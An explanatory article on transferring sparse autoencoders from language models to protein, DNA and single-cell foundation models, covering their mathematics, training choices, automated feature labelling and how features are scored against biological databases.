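# Transferring sparse autoencoders from language models to protein, genomic and single-cell models

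## What sparse autoencoders are, and what the biological models learn from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a learned set of thousands. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to something a person can recognise. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers refined it on language models, and since late 2024 they have also applied it to models of proteins, DNA and gene activity in single cells.

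### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers: for each token the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to what is already there. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it, with normalisation steps left out, as

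h(L) = h(0) + Σ [attn(k) + mlp(k)], summed over the layers k = 1, …, L

where h(0) is the token's initial vector, attn(k) and mlp(k) are the outputs of the two modules in layer k, and h(L) is the residual stream after layer L. The vector at any one point in the network, for one token, is the activation there.

A neuron is a single entry of an activation. The obvious way to interpret a network is to ask what each neuron responds to, but this works only for some neurons. A neuron can fairly be labelled "blue" if its value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if raising or lowering that value moves the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the individual axes, so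 a concept may lie along any direction in the space and need not line up with a neuron.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than n concepts, some of their directions must overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the result as interference, meaning that reading the network along one concept's direction also picks up part of any overlapping concept in the same input.

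Interference between concepts is tolerable when the concepts are rare. Suppose that two concepts share a single dimension, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. A readout that clips negative values to zero can recover the first, and the same readout with the sign reversed can recover the second. This fails only on inputs that contain both concepts, which become scarce as the concepts become rarer. Shi and colleagues report that recovery becomes nearly perfect when the concepts are extremely rare, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. This is the main theoretical reason for looking for sparse descriptions of activations instead of using an ordinary linear method.

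Superposition remains a hypothesis for large trained networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they also arise when a network stores its concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues add that sparse methods can return readable components even when there is no superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, researchers run the larger model over a big body of data, record its activations at one chosen place, and leave the model itself unchanged. The SAE then learns to compress and rebuild those recordings. Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let m be the number of units in the SAE, with m larger than n. The encoder computes

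z = ReLU(E x + b)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = D z + c

E is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each of the m units, and b holds one learned offset per unit. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is a list of m values, most of them zero if training goes well. D is a second matrix with m columns, and c is another learned offset. Each unit is a feature, which some papers call a "latent". Its activation value is its entry in z, and its direction in the model's activation space is its column in D. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

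Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z and λ is a positive number the researcher chooses to set the penalty's strength. Penalizing the number of active features directly would express the aim better, but that count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient-based training no signal. Researchers also usually fix the length of every column of D at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

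The ratio m/n is the expansion factor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 as typical values for language models. With an expansion factor of 32, the dictionary for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, has 73,728 features.

A toy case shows what each part does. Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary of three directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle:

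d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the three directions represent legal language, DNA sequences and French. The first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts and the second's with two, so both neurons are polysemantic. A legal passage produces x = (2, 0), which is 2d₁. If the encoder's rows are the same three directions and its offsets are zero, it computes the overlaps 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative overlaps to zero, giving the code z = (2, 0, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds x exactly.

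Because the three directions sum to zero, the code z = (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) also reconstructs x exactly, so the two codes have the same reconstruction error. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the first code and 3.5λ for the second, so the first has the lower total loss. The choice between decompositions therefore depends on the preference for sparsity, which is an assumption about how the network stores concepts.

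A patent on a gene might contain legal language at strength 2 and DNA at strength 1. The activation is then 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and its overlaps with the encoder's directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the DNA feature is zero although DNA is present. An exact sparse code exists, (2, 1, 0), and older dictionary-learning methods would find it by solving a separate optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead uses a single pass through the encoder, which can miss the exact code but is fast enough for the enormous numbers of activations in modern models. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps between feature directions are usually much smaller than in this example, but they are not zero.

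The L1 penalty has a side effect as well. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the plain legal passage is lowest when the legal feature takes the value 1.95 instead of the correct 2. This shrinkage is one reason why researchers have developed variants of the SAE, though some of the variants address other weaknesses:

- A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report values of k from 32 to 150 as common.
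- A BatchTopK SAE spends the same budget across a batch of inputs, keeping the Bk largest values among B inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, and an input's features no longer depend on its neighbours in the batch.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and passes values above it unchanged.
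- A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each of them to rebuild the activation by itself, which pushes general features into the small inner dictionary and specific ones into the outer layers.

A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse layer, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder therefore describes a step of computation rather than a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which helps in tracing how one feature affects another.

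No variant is best on every measure, and Barez and colleagues note that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results in practice. All variants share some known faults. Features may be dead, meaning they never activate. A broad feature may split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that one word activates instead. Training from different random starting points also produces different dictionaries, which often share fewer than half of their features.

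The size of a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a model represents. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found 82,525 active features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity, and concluded that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But that total combines 18 separate dictionaries, one per layer, and each had room for 4,608 features because the study set the expansion factor to four. The count shows that the SAEs used nearly all the features available to them, but it cannot establish how many distinct concepts Geneformer represents or that superposition explains the count.

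### What the biological models read and predict

An SAE can be trained on activations from any network that computes vectors for a sequence of tokens, so the equations above apply to biological models as well as language models. Biological models differ in what a token is and what they have to predict, and both affect the features an SAE can find.

Proteins are the closest case to text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the order of the chain largely determines the shape it folds into and so its function. A protein domain is a stretch of the chain that folds and works as a unit and recurs in many proteins. The zinc finger, a small domain held together by a zinc ion, is a common example and often binds DNA. ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, takes amino-acid sequences as input, with one amino acid per token. Meta AI's *ESM Metagenomic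 Atlas* (2022) describes the training task as filling in blanks, as in "GL_KKE_AHY_G". The model receives a natural protein with some amino acids masked and predicts the missing ones from the context on both sides. The ESM-2 models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

Knowing about protein structure helps a model fill in blanks, even though the model never sees a structure. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein, and evolution then tends to change them together, so one helps to predict the other. Meta AI reports that information about three-dimensional shape emerges in ESM-2's internal states from this training alone. But Simon and Zou (2024), who trained SAEs on ESM-2 in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that protein language models mostly store such patterns of joint variation and have not learned the underlying physics. A feature that fires on every zinc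 finger would be compatible with a model that had stored these patterns or one that had learned the physics.

DNA is a longer text with a smaller alphabet, the four nucleotides A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. For many genes, the cell then uses the RNA as a template for a protein, and each group of three nucleotides, called a codon, specifies one amino acid. In animals, plants and fungi, the coding sequence is usually split into pieces. The cell cuts stretches called introns out of the RNA and joins the remaining stretches, called exons. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short, characteristic DNA sequences and increase or decrease how often particular genes are copied.

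In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a genomic language model, on DNA from all domains of life. Each token is one nucleotide, and the model can process up to a million of them at once. The larger of the two original versions has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. According to the README of the *Evo 2* code repository, the training was autoregressive, meaning that the model predicts each nucleotide from the ones before it. Its architecture combines attention with convolutions, which mix information from nearby or distant positions in a fixed pattern, so it is not a pure transformer. It still has a vector at every position, and SAEs can be applied to those vectors.

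ESM-2 uses the whole protein to represent each amino acid, whereas Evo 2 uses only the preceding sequence to represent each nucleotide. This matters when interpreting their features. For example, an Evo 2 feature that marks the start of an exon must either rely on upstream cues or activate slightly after the exon begins.

Brixi and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 had learned anything about genes from predicting the next nucleotide. Its training data contained no annotation of genes or codons. They changed single nucleotides around the starts of thousands of protein-coding genes and measured how each change affected the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. Changes within the start codon had a strong effect. After the start codon, the effect rose and fell every three nucleotides, and it was weaker at the codon position where a change often leaves the amino acid the same.

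Single-cell models learn from data that is even less like language. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron use them differently. Gene expression is how much a cell uses a gene, and single-cell RNA sequencing measures it by counting the RNA molecules from each gene in one cell. The result is a table of counts in which the genes have no natural order. The review *Single-cell foundation models* calls this a basic obstacle, since transformers generally expect their input as a sequence. Geneformer and scGPT get around it in different ways.

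Geneformer represents a cell as a ranked list of genes. It divides each gene's measured expression in the cell by that gene's median non-zero expression across the whole training collection, then sorts the genes from highest to lowest. Each token is a gene, and its position in the list reflects its relative expression but not the exact amount. The division lowers the rank of genes that are highly expressed in every cell. It raises the rank of genes such as those for transcription factors, which may produce little RNA even when active but vary a great deal between cell types.

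Geneformer, like ESM-2, learns to fill in blanks from context on both sides. Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*, trained the original model on 29.9 million cells, masking 15% of the genes in each cell and having the model predict which gene belonged in each masked position from the genes left visible. Kendiukhov's study uses a later version with 316 million parameters, which Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, report training with the same 15% masking on about 104 million cells. Kendiukhov instead gives the training data as about 30 million cells and the objective as next-token prediction, in contrast to scGPT's masked prediction. Geneformer's objective is in fact much closer to scGPT's than this comparison suggests. The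 error doesn't affect the extracted features, but a contrast between next-token and masked prediction cannot explain any difference between the two models.

The task is hard because the model must name the exact gene out of a vocabulary of 20,271. Chen and colleagues compared Geneformer with a simple rule that always guesses the gene most often found at the masked rank. The rule was almost never right, and a Geneformer trained on only a tenth of the data did significantly better. The team left malignant cells and immortalised cell lines out of the training collection because mutations in such cells may change what a gene does.

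scGPT keeps the expression values. Each token combines a gene's identity with its expression level, which the model receives as one of a set of bins, according to *Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning*. The model was trained on about 33 million human cells to reconstruct the hidden values of some genes. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* gives the loss as the mean squared error between true and predicted values. Keeping the values also has a drawback, because most entries in single-cell data are zero. According to the survey *Foundation models in omics research*, a model trained with a squared-error loss on such data can drift towards the trivial answer of predicting zero everywhere.

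Both single-cell objectives reward the model for learning co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. If gene A is usually on when gene B is on, seeing one helps predict the other, whether A switches on B, B switches on A, or a third gene controls both. Neither objective requires the model to tell these cases apart.

### The missing list of features

Training an SAE on a language model produces thousands of unnamed features. The standard way to name one is to collect the inputs on which it is most active, have a person or another language model describe what they share, and test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that passing this test supports only a limited claim, because the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at random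 values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures, so a good score doesn't require much learning.

In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 dimensions by adding up directions from a known set of 3,200, about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and TopK recovered 43%. These percentages may not carry over to trained networks, because the study's directions were random and a trained network's may be better organised. With real activations, the true directions are unknown, so a researcher could measure the variance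 explained but not the share of directions recovered.

Nobody has drawn up, independently of the models, a list of the concepts that a language model should contain, so Simon and Zou describe the judging of features in these models as still subjective. In chess and Othello, the state of the board at each move is known, and researchers have scored SAE features against it. For proteins, Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators mark binding sites, domains and other properties along each protein's sequence, and scored their features against 433 of its concepts.

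## Adapting sparse autoencoders to biological sequences and cells

The encoder, the decoder and the loss carry over from language models unchanged. A researcher must still choose which vectors to record and from which layer, how many features to allow, how many can be active at once, and what data to run through the model. The method for labelling features has to change more, because people cannot read the inputs.

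### Choosing the settings

The table below compares five SAEs. Simon and Zou used the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, and Kendiukhov used Geneformer and scGPT. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes the SAE it trained for the Evo 2 team. In *ESMC SAE Overview*, the research organisation Biohub documents the SAEs it released for ESMC, a newer family of protein language models. Yoo's slides on the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, which have the same title, give the amount of training data for ESMC.

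| Model | Layer | Features per SAE | Active features per token | SAE training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | all 6 | 10,240 | varies (L1 penalty) | 5 million proteins |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 26 of 32 | 32,768 | varies (BatchTopK) | equal parts eukaryotic and prokaryotic genomes |
| Geneformer | all 18 | 4,608 | 32 | 1 million gene positions from one cell line |
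| scGPT | all 12 | 2,048 | 32 | 3.6 million gene positions from three tissues |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 60 of 80 | 16,384 | 64 | 8 billion amino acids |

Most of this work trains SAEs on the residual stream. Biohub also released SAEs trained on the output of each MLP before it joins the residual stream. Their features are specific to what that layer computes, whereas residual-stream features may give a more global picture. Researchers must also choose which token positions to include. Simon and Zou left out the special tokens at the ends of each protein and gave ESM-2 complete, unmasked sequences. They acknowledge that this leaves open what ESM-2 represents at masked positions, where it makes its predictions during training. The tokens of Geneformer and scGPT are genes, so their features describe genes in context, and researchers have to average over a cell's genes to describe the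 whole cell.

With a small model, researchers can avoid choosing a layer by training an SAE on every one. Goodfire tried several layers of Evo 2 and chose layer 26, where the features looked most biologically interesting on first inspection. That is later than in Goodfire's work on language models, and the company conjectures that Evo 2's small vocabulary is the reason. A language model selects each token from a very large vocabulary, which takes up some of its last layers. Evo 2 mostly selects among four letters, so once it has detected the relevant patterns, it may need few further layers to turn them into a prediction, and biological features could remain visible close to the output.

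The evidence for this conjecture is thin. Biohub also chose a late layer, about 75% of the way through each ESMC model, and these models have a small vocabulary of some 20 amino acids. But Biohub says it chose this depth because representations there often transfer best to other tasks, and it describes similar findings in large language models, which have large vocabularies. The best layer may also depend on the concept. Yoo reports that in the largest ESMC model, middle layers carry the most information about an enzyme's class, and later layers carry the most about contacts between distant amino acids. A cleaner test of Goodfire's idea would compare DNA models that differ only in how many nucleotides make up a token.

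Dictionary size affects how specific features are. Biohub explains that with a small dictionary, a single feature might activate at all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Simon and Zou's expansion factor of 32 is typical of language models, and Kendiukhov's factor of four is far below it. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of ESMC's activations as 2,560, so an SAE with 16,384 features has an expansion factor of 6.4. No theory determines the right value. For one layer of each ESMC model, Biohub released SAEs for every combination of five dictionary sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072 features, and six values of k, from 16 to 512.

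A Matryoshka SAE avoids the need to choose a single size. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this design to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 because protein structure is also organised at several scales. The Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's language modelling and structure prediction as well as or better than L1 and TopK SAEs did.

The number of active features needs to suit the model's width. Kendiukhov used k = 32 for both single-cell models, which allows one active feature for every 36 dimensions in Geneformer but one for every 16 in scGPT. On average, the SAEs explained 81.7% of the variance in Geneformer's activations and 90.2% in scGPT's. Kendiukhov suggests that this is because a fourfold expansion is less extreme in scGPT, the narrower model. Since the expansion factor is the same in both, a simpler explanation seems to be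 that scGPT's SAEs have more active features per dimension.

Goodfire began with standard ReLU SAEs because it was worried about features active on a large share of inputs. When none appeared, it switched to BatchTopK, which gave a better training loss and features that looked equally crisp.

Protein databases can also help researchers choose SAE settings, an option rarely available for text. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with different L1 penalties and learning rates, then kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. This selects directly for features a biologist would recognise, but it also means that each published SAE is the best of 20 on the kind of score later used to judge it. Simon and Zou computed the final scores on separate proteins, but from the same database.

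The amount of training data varies much more than the other settings. Simon and Zou trained each SAE for 500,000 steps on batches of 2,048 amino acids, or about a billion in total. Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer SAEs for five passes over a million gene positions. According to Goodfire, SAEs find useful features with relatively little data compared with the models they are trained on, so it could use only high-quality reference genomes. It mixed eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) and prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) evenly, hoping to find features specific to one group and features common to both.

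The composition of the data is a bigger concern for Geneformer. Kendiukhov trained its main SAEs on 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line of a kind that Geneformer's training data left out. The scGPT SAEs were trained on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells, so differences between the two sets of features may come from the cells as well as the models. Kendiukhov later trained Geneformer SAEs at four layers on an equal mix of K562 and the three tissues, which allows a fairer comparison.

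Features also need a common scale before anyone can compare them. Simon and Zou divided each feature's activation by its maximum over 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. Biohub applies a further weight, as search engines do for rare words:

normalised activation = (activation / maximum) × log(N / f)

where N is the number of proteins in a large reference database and f is the number in which the feature is active at all. The weight is near zero for a feature that is active in almost every protein and grows as the feature becomes rarer.

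### Naming features when nobody can read the inputs

A text feature is usually named by reading the inputs that activate it, but a set of amino-acid or nucleotide strings means little even to an expert. A person or language model labeling a biological feature therefore relies on database records about the inputs, such as protein names, families, annotated sites and known gene functions.

The main risk is that a language model can produce a plausible name for almost any gene list. Its training text covers many genes, and most genes take part in several processes, so it can usually find a theme that links some of the listed genes and ignore the rest. A plausible name is therefore very weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning. A useful control would give the model random lists of equally well-studied genes and count how often it returns a confident name.

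Labels from statistical tests can mislead too. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and looked for known gene sets over-represented among them. One Geneformer feature received the label "B cell activation", although the SAE was trained only on K562 cells, which are not B cells. The overlap may be real, but the SAE cannot have learned this feature from activated B cells.

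Simon and Zou tested their labels by using them to make predictions. Fewer than 20% of their features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a random sample of 1,200 features. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each feature, they chose about 40 proteins that covered the whole range of peak activation, including ten on which the feature was silent.
2. They gave Claude a table with each protein's database record, its peak activation, and the positions and identities of the amino acids that activated the feature.
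3. Claude wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary.
4. Claude then received the records of other proteins, without activations, and used the description to predict the peak activation on each.

The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, which is good evidence that many descriptions captured something real about which proteins activate a feature. It is weaker evidence about what the feature detects inside those proteins, because the test scored one number per protein, and correctly guessing the protein family might be enough to predict that number. The test proteins also covered all levels of activation, whereas most proteins in an ordinary database might not activate a given feature at all, so an overly broad description would produce more false positives there. Simon and Zou found almost no relation between how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot and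 how well its description predicted activation (r = 0.11), and they conclude that language models can describe features for which no annotation exists.

The ESMC team extended automated labelling to a whole dictionary. According to Yoo, GPT-5 agents proposed a description for each feature from its most activating Swiss-Prot proteins, checked it against held-out proteins, and revised it over several rounds. Hu and colleagues report that 3,096 of the 16,384 descriptions concern structural motifs, 2,984 ligand-binding sites, 2,254 domains and 1,189 catalytic function, with the rest spread over ten other categories.

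*ESMC SAE Features*, the published table of these descriptions, presents them as the team's best understanding and notes that they may miss nuances. It also gives each feature a threshold above which a user can rely on the description. Many descriptions are precise. One feature, for example, peaks at every seventh amino acid along coiled coils, which are helices wound around each other. Other descriptions are so broad that it is hard to see what would contradict them. One refers to "a protein's principal functional region", which may be the core of a folded domain or a short motif in a disordered stretch. Another covers collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. The feature it describes is active in about 51 million of the 208 million proteins in the reference database. Collagen can account for very few of those, and the feature may well have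 no single meaning.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features and their descriptions separately, because a precise description can be false and a labeller can miss a feature's clear meaning. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and their complexes. To test each of 141 features without using its description, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein, four that activated the feature and one from elsewhere, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Seventeen features reached the pass mark of 50% accuracy, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

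Even this test measured less than its designers intended. It could identify features that respond to one kind of amino acid, but it gave no evidence that Claude recognised the biological context. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than Claude over all the trials, 36.3% against 34.3%, and passed 16 of the same 17 features. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other four, Claude was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing.

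Jedryszek and Crook then checked the descriptions of the 17 features by splitting each into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. For a description such as "zinc-coordination residues", they checked whether the histidines and cysteines that activated the feature lay at annotated zinc sites more often than other histidines and cysteines did. If they had compared them with all other residues, any feature for cysteine would have looked like a zinc feature, because cysteines often bind zinc. All 17 claims about amino acids held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. Some of the five failures may reflect sparse data rather than false descriptions. Conversely, one feature fell short of the pass mark in the odd-one-out test, yet its description as a zinc-binding feature agreed with the annotations.

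Other groups bring in more evidence or build the labels into training. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, combine language-model descriptions with more than 20 annotation sources and a comparison of the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where a feature activates. The shape comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on existing descriptions of the protein. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) use biological concepts to guide the training of an SAE called ProtSAE, so that its features line up with those concepts. A match with those concepts therefore can't count as an independent discovery about the protein model.

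### Starting from the concept

Brixi and colleagues avoided the naming problem for Evo 2 by working in the opposite direction. They began with a concept that a DNA model would need for its predictions, such as coding sequence, and searched for the features that represent it. The method, contrastive feature search, takes a stretch of annotated DNA, for example 100,000 nucleotides, and computes the SAE's feature values at every position. For each feature j it then calculates

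sⱼ = (mean of zⱼ inside the concept) − (mean of zⱼ outside it)

and keeps the ten or so features with the largest differences as candidates.

The subtraction removes features that are equally active throughout the stretch. Suppose the DNA comes from a bacterium and one feature, which responds to bacterial DNA in general, averages 3.0 both inside and outside genes. Another feature averages 2.0 inside genes and 0.1 outside. Ranking by the average inside genes would put the bacterial feature first, but ranking by the difference would put the other feature first, because its difference is 1.9 and the bacterial feature's is zero.

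Contrastive search can find only concepts that someone has annotated, and it cannot separate a concept from whatever else differs between the two sets of positions. For instance, coding DNA tends to contain more G and C than non-coding DNA, so a feature that only tracks G and C content could rank highly in a search for genes. Because the ranking uses average activation, a strong feature with many false positives can also outrank a weaker but more precise one. Brixi and colleagues therefore also checked the candidates with F1 scores, which penalise both false positives and missed positions.

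## What counts as biological ground truth, and how a feature is scored against it

Researchers score features against biological records, some of which rest on more direct evidence than others. Curators list a gene under a process because papers connect the two, whereas in a mutation experiment, researchers change one amino acid and measure the result. The table below orders the records from the least direct evidence to the most direct.

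| Evidence | How researchers produce it | What a matching feature would show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene sets: Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome | Curators and software assign genes to processes and pathways | It groups genes that take part in the same process | Famous genes have far more entries than obscure ones, and the sets overlap |
| Labelled positions: Swiss-Prot, RefSeq, JASPAR | Curators summarise experiments, and software labels similar sequences | It marks the same positions as a known site, domain or exon | Many real sites have no label |
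| Solved structures: Protein Data Bank | Laboratories locate atoms with X-rays, electron microscopy or magnetic resonance | It marks amino acids that touch or share a local shape | Flexible proteins are scarce, and a shape does not reveal a function |
| Measured effects of mutations | Laboratories make many variants of a protein or a stretch of DNA and measure how well each works | It marks positions that matter for the measured function | Each experiment covers few molecules and few functions |
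| Perturbation screens | Laboratories switch off many genes, one at a time, and measure the effect on cells | It responds to the consequences of changing a particular gene | Some effects are indirect, and results from one cell type may not hold in another |

The order is only a rough guide, because the best record depends on the concept. RefSeq, a collection of reference gene annotations, is much more useful than a perturbation screen for a feature that seems to mark exons.

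### Gaps in the records

Even a single database mixes different kinds of evidence. Swiss-Prot curators record experimental results, but they also extend annotations to untested proteins with similar sequences. A protein model that has only learned to recognise similar sequences could match these extended annotations perfectly. A missing annotation is also hard to interpret, since it often means nobody has looked. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that researchers must find and align regions that share a function to identify a short functional motif, and the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 motifs in 2025.

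For DNA, a label for a transcription factor's binding site may not be based on observed binding. JASPAR stores a profile of the sequence each factor prefers, and software labels a genome by scanning it for stretches that fit. In a given cell, a factor binds only some of these stretches. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, used these labels on human chromosome 14 to score an SAE trained on HyenaDNA, a small genomic language model. They found features that matched particular motifs with relatively high precision but variable recall. This suggests that HyenaDNA represents the motifs, but the labels can't show whether it distinguishes the sites that factors bind from those they don't. Guan and colleagues attribute the variable recall to the complexity of regulatory DNA. HyenaDNA, like Evo 2, uses only the preceding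 sequence, so recall may also be lower at the start of each site.

Protein structures can be used to test features without functional labels. For each feature, Simon and Zou found the amino acid with the highest activation in each of 100 proteins. They averaged the activations of amino acids within 6 ångströms of it in the folded protein, and separately those of its neighbours along the chain, then compared both averages with those from shuffled activations. A feature that is active on neighbours in space but not along the chain carries some information about the fold. However, AlphaFold, a neural network, predicted the structures, so a match partly reflects agreement between two models that both learned from natural sequences.

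Gene sets can omit many of a model's input genes. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained SAEs on scGPT and on scVI, a smaller single-cell model. Of scGPT's 1,200 input genes, 270 belonged to no biological process in the Gene Ontology, as did 5,113 of scVI's 8,000. Claye and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which interpretations lean towards what people have already studied.

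A perturbation screen measures effects directly, but researchers may still need a curated list to score a feature against it. Kendiukhov used cells in which a screen had suppressed one of 48 transcription factors, and tested whether the features that changed were enriched for that factor's known targets. Only three of the 48 factors passed. The targets came from TRRUST, a database that covers only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, so a feature that responded to real targets missing from the database would have counted as a failure.

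### Scoring a feature against labelled positions

To score a feature against labelled positions, a researcher sets a threshold, treats the feature as active wherever its value is higher, and calculates

precision = active positions with the label / all active positions

recall = active positions with the label / all positions with the label

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. This causes trouble when a feature is more specific than the label. One of Simon and Zou's features is active at two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which occurs in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test data, its precision was perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so two positions per domain gave a recall of only 0.011, and

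F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.011 / (1.0 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

The feature was active in all the domains but still scored close to zero. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid but redefined recall as the share of domains in which the feature is active at least once. By that definition, the feature's recall and domain-adjusted F1 are both 1.0.

The adjustment rewards features that pick out a consistent part of a larger domain. It also gives the same perfect score to a feature that activates across the whole domain and a feature that activates on only one amino acid in it. The label "tyrosine recombinase" therefore identifies where the feature activates but not what it responds to there, which could be the active site's chemistry or just a sequence typical of the family.

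The adjustment also makes it easier for a feature to match a concept. Simon and Zou count a match when F1 is above 0.5, so if recall is 1.0, a precision just above one third is enough. Three of their features are labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria. One is specific to these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels more generally, so the label is too narrow for them even though both count as matches.

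A random feature can come close to passing when a label is common and covers long stretches. Suppose a label covers 30% of all amino acids in stretches of 100, and a feature is active on a random 10% of positions. Its precision is 0.3 and its recall per amino acid is 0.1, for an ordinary F1 of 0.15. But it will almost always be active somewhere in each stretch, so its recall per domain is nearly 1.0 and its adjusted F1 is 0.46. Disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, are an example of a concept at risk. Shuffling each feature's activations within every protein and rescoring them would show how much of an F1 score comes from this effect.

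Choosing the best match adds another source of error. For each of 433 concepts, Simon and Zou searched 10,240 features at five thresholds, which makes about 22 million scores per layer. The highest of so many scores will be partly due to luck. Suppose a rare concept occurs in 11 domains, and each feature has a 0.1 probability of activating in any given domain, whatever the domain is. The chance that one feature activates in at least five of the 11 is about 0.003, yet about 28 of the 10,240 features will do so. On new proteins, these features would activate in only about one domain in ten. Requiring high precision removes many lucky features, but the search also favours those whose precision is high by luck.

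Simon and Zou randomly split 50,000 proteins into two halves, chose the best feature for each concept on one half and reported its F1 on the other. This corrects for features that were chosen because they scored well by chance. But Swiss-Prot contains many closely related proteins from different species, so the held-out score may not show whether a feature recognises the concept in unfamiliar protein families. Keeping each family entirely on one side of the split would be a harder test.

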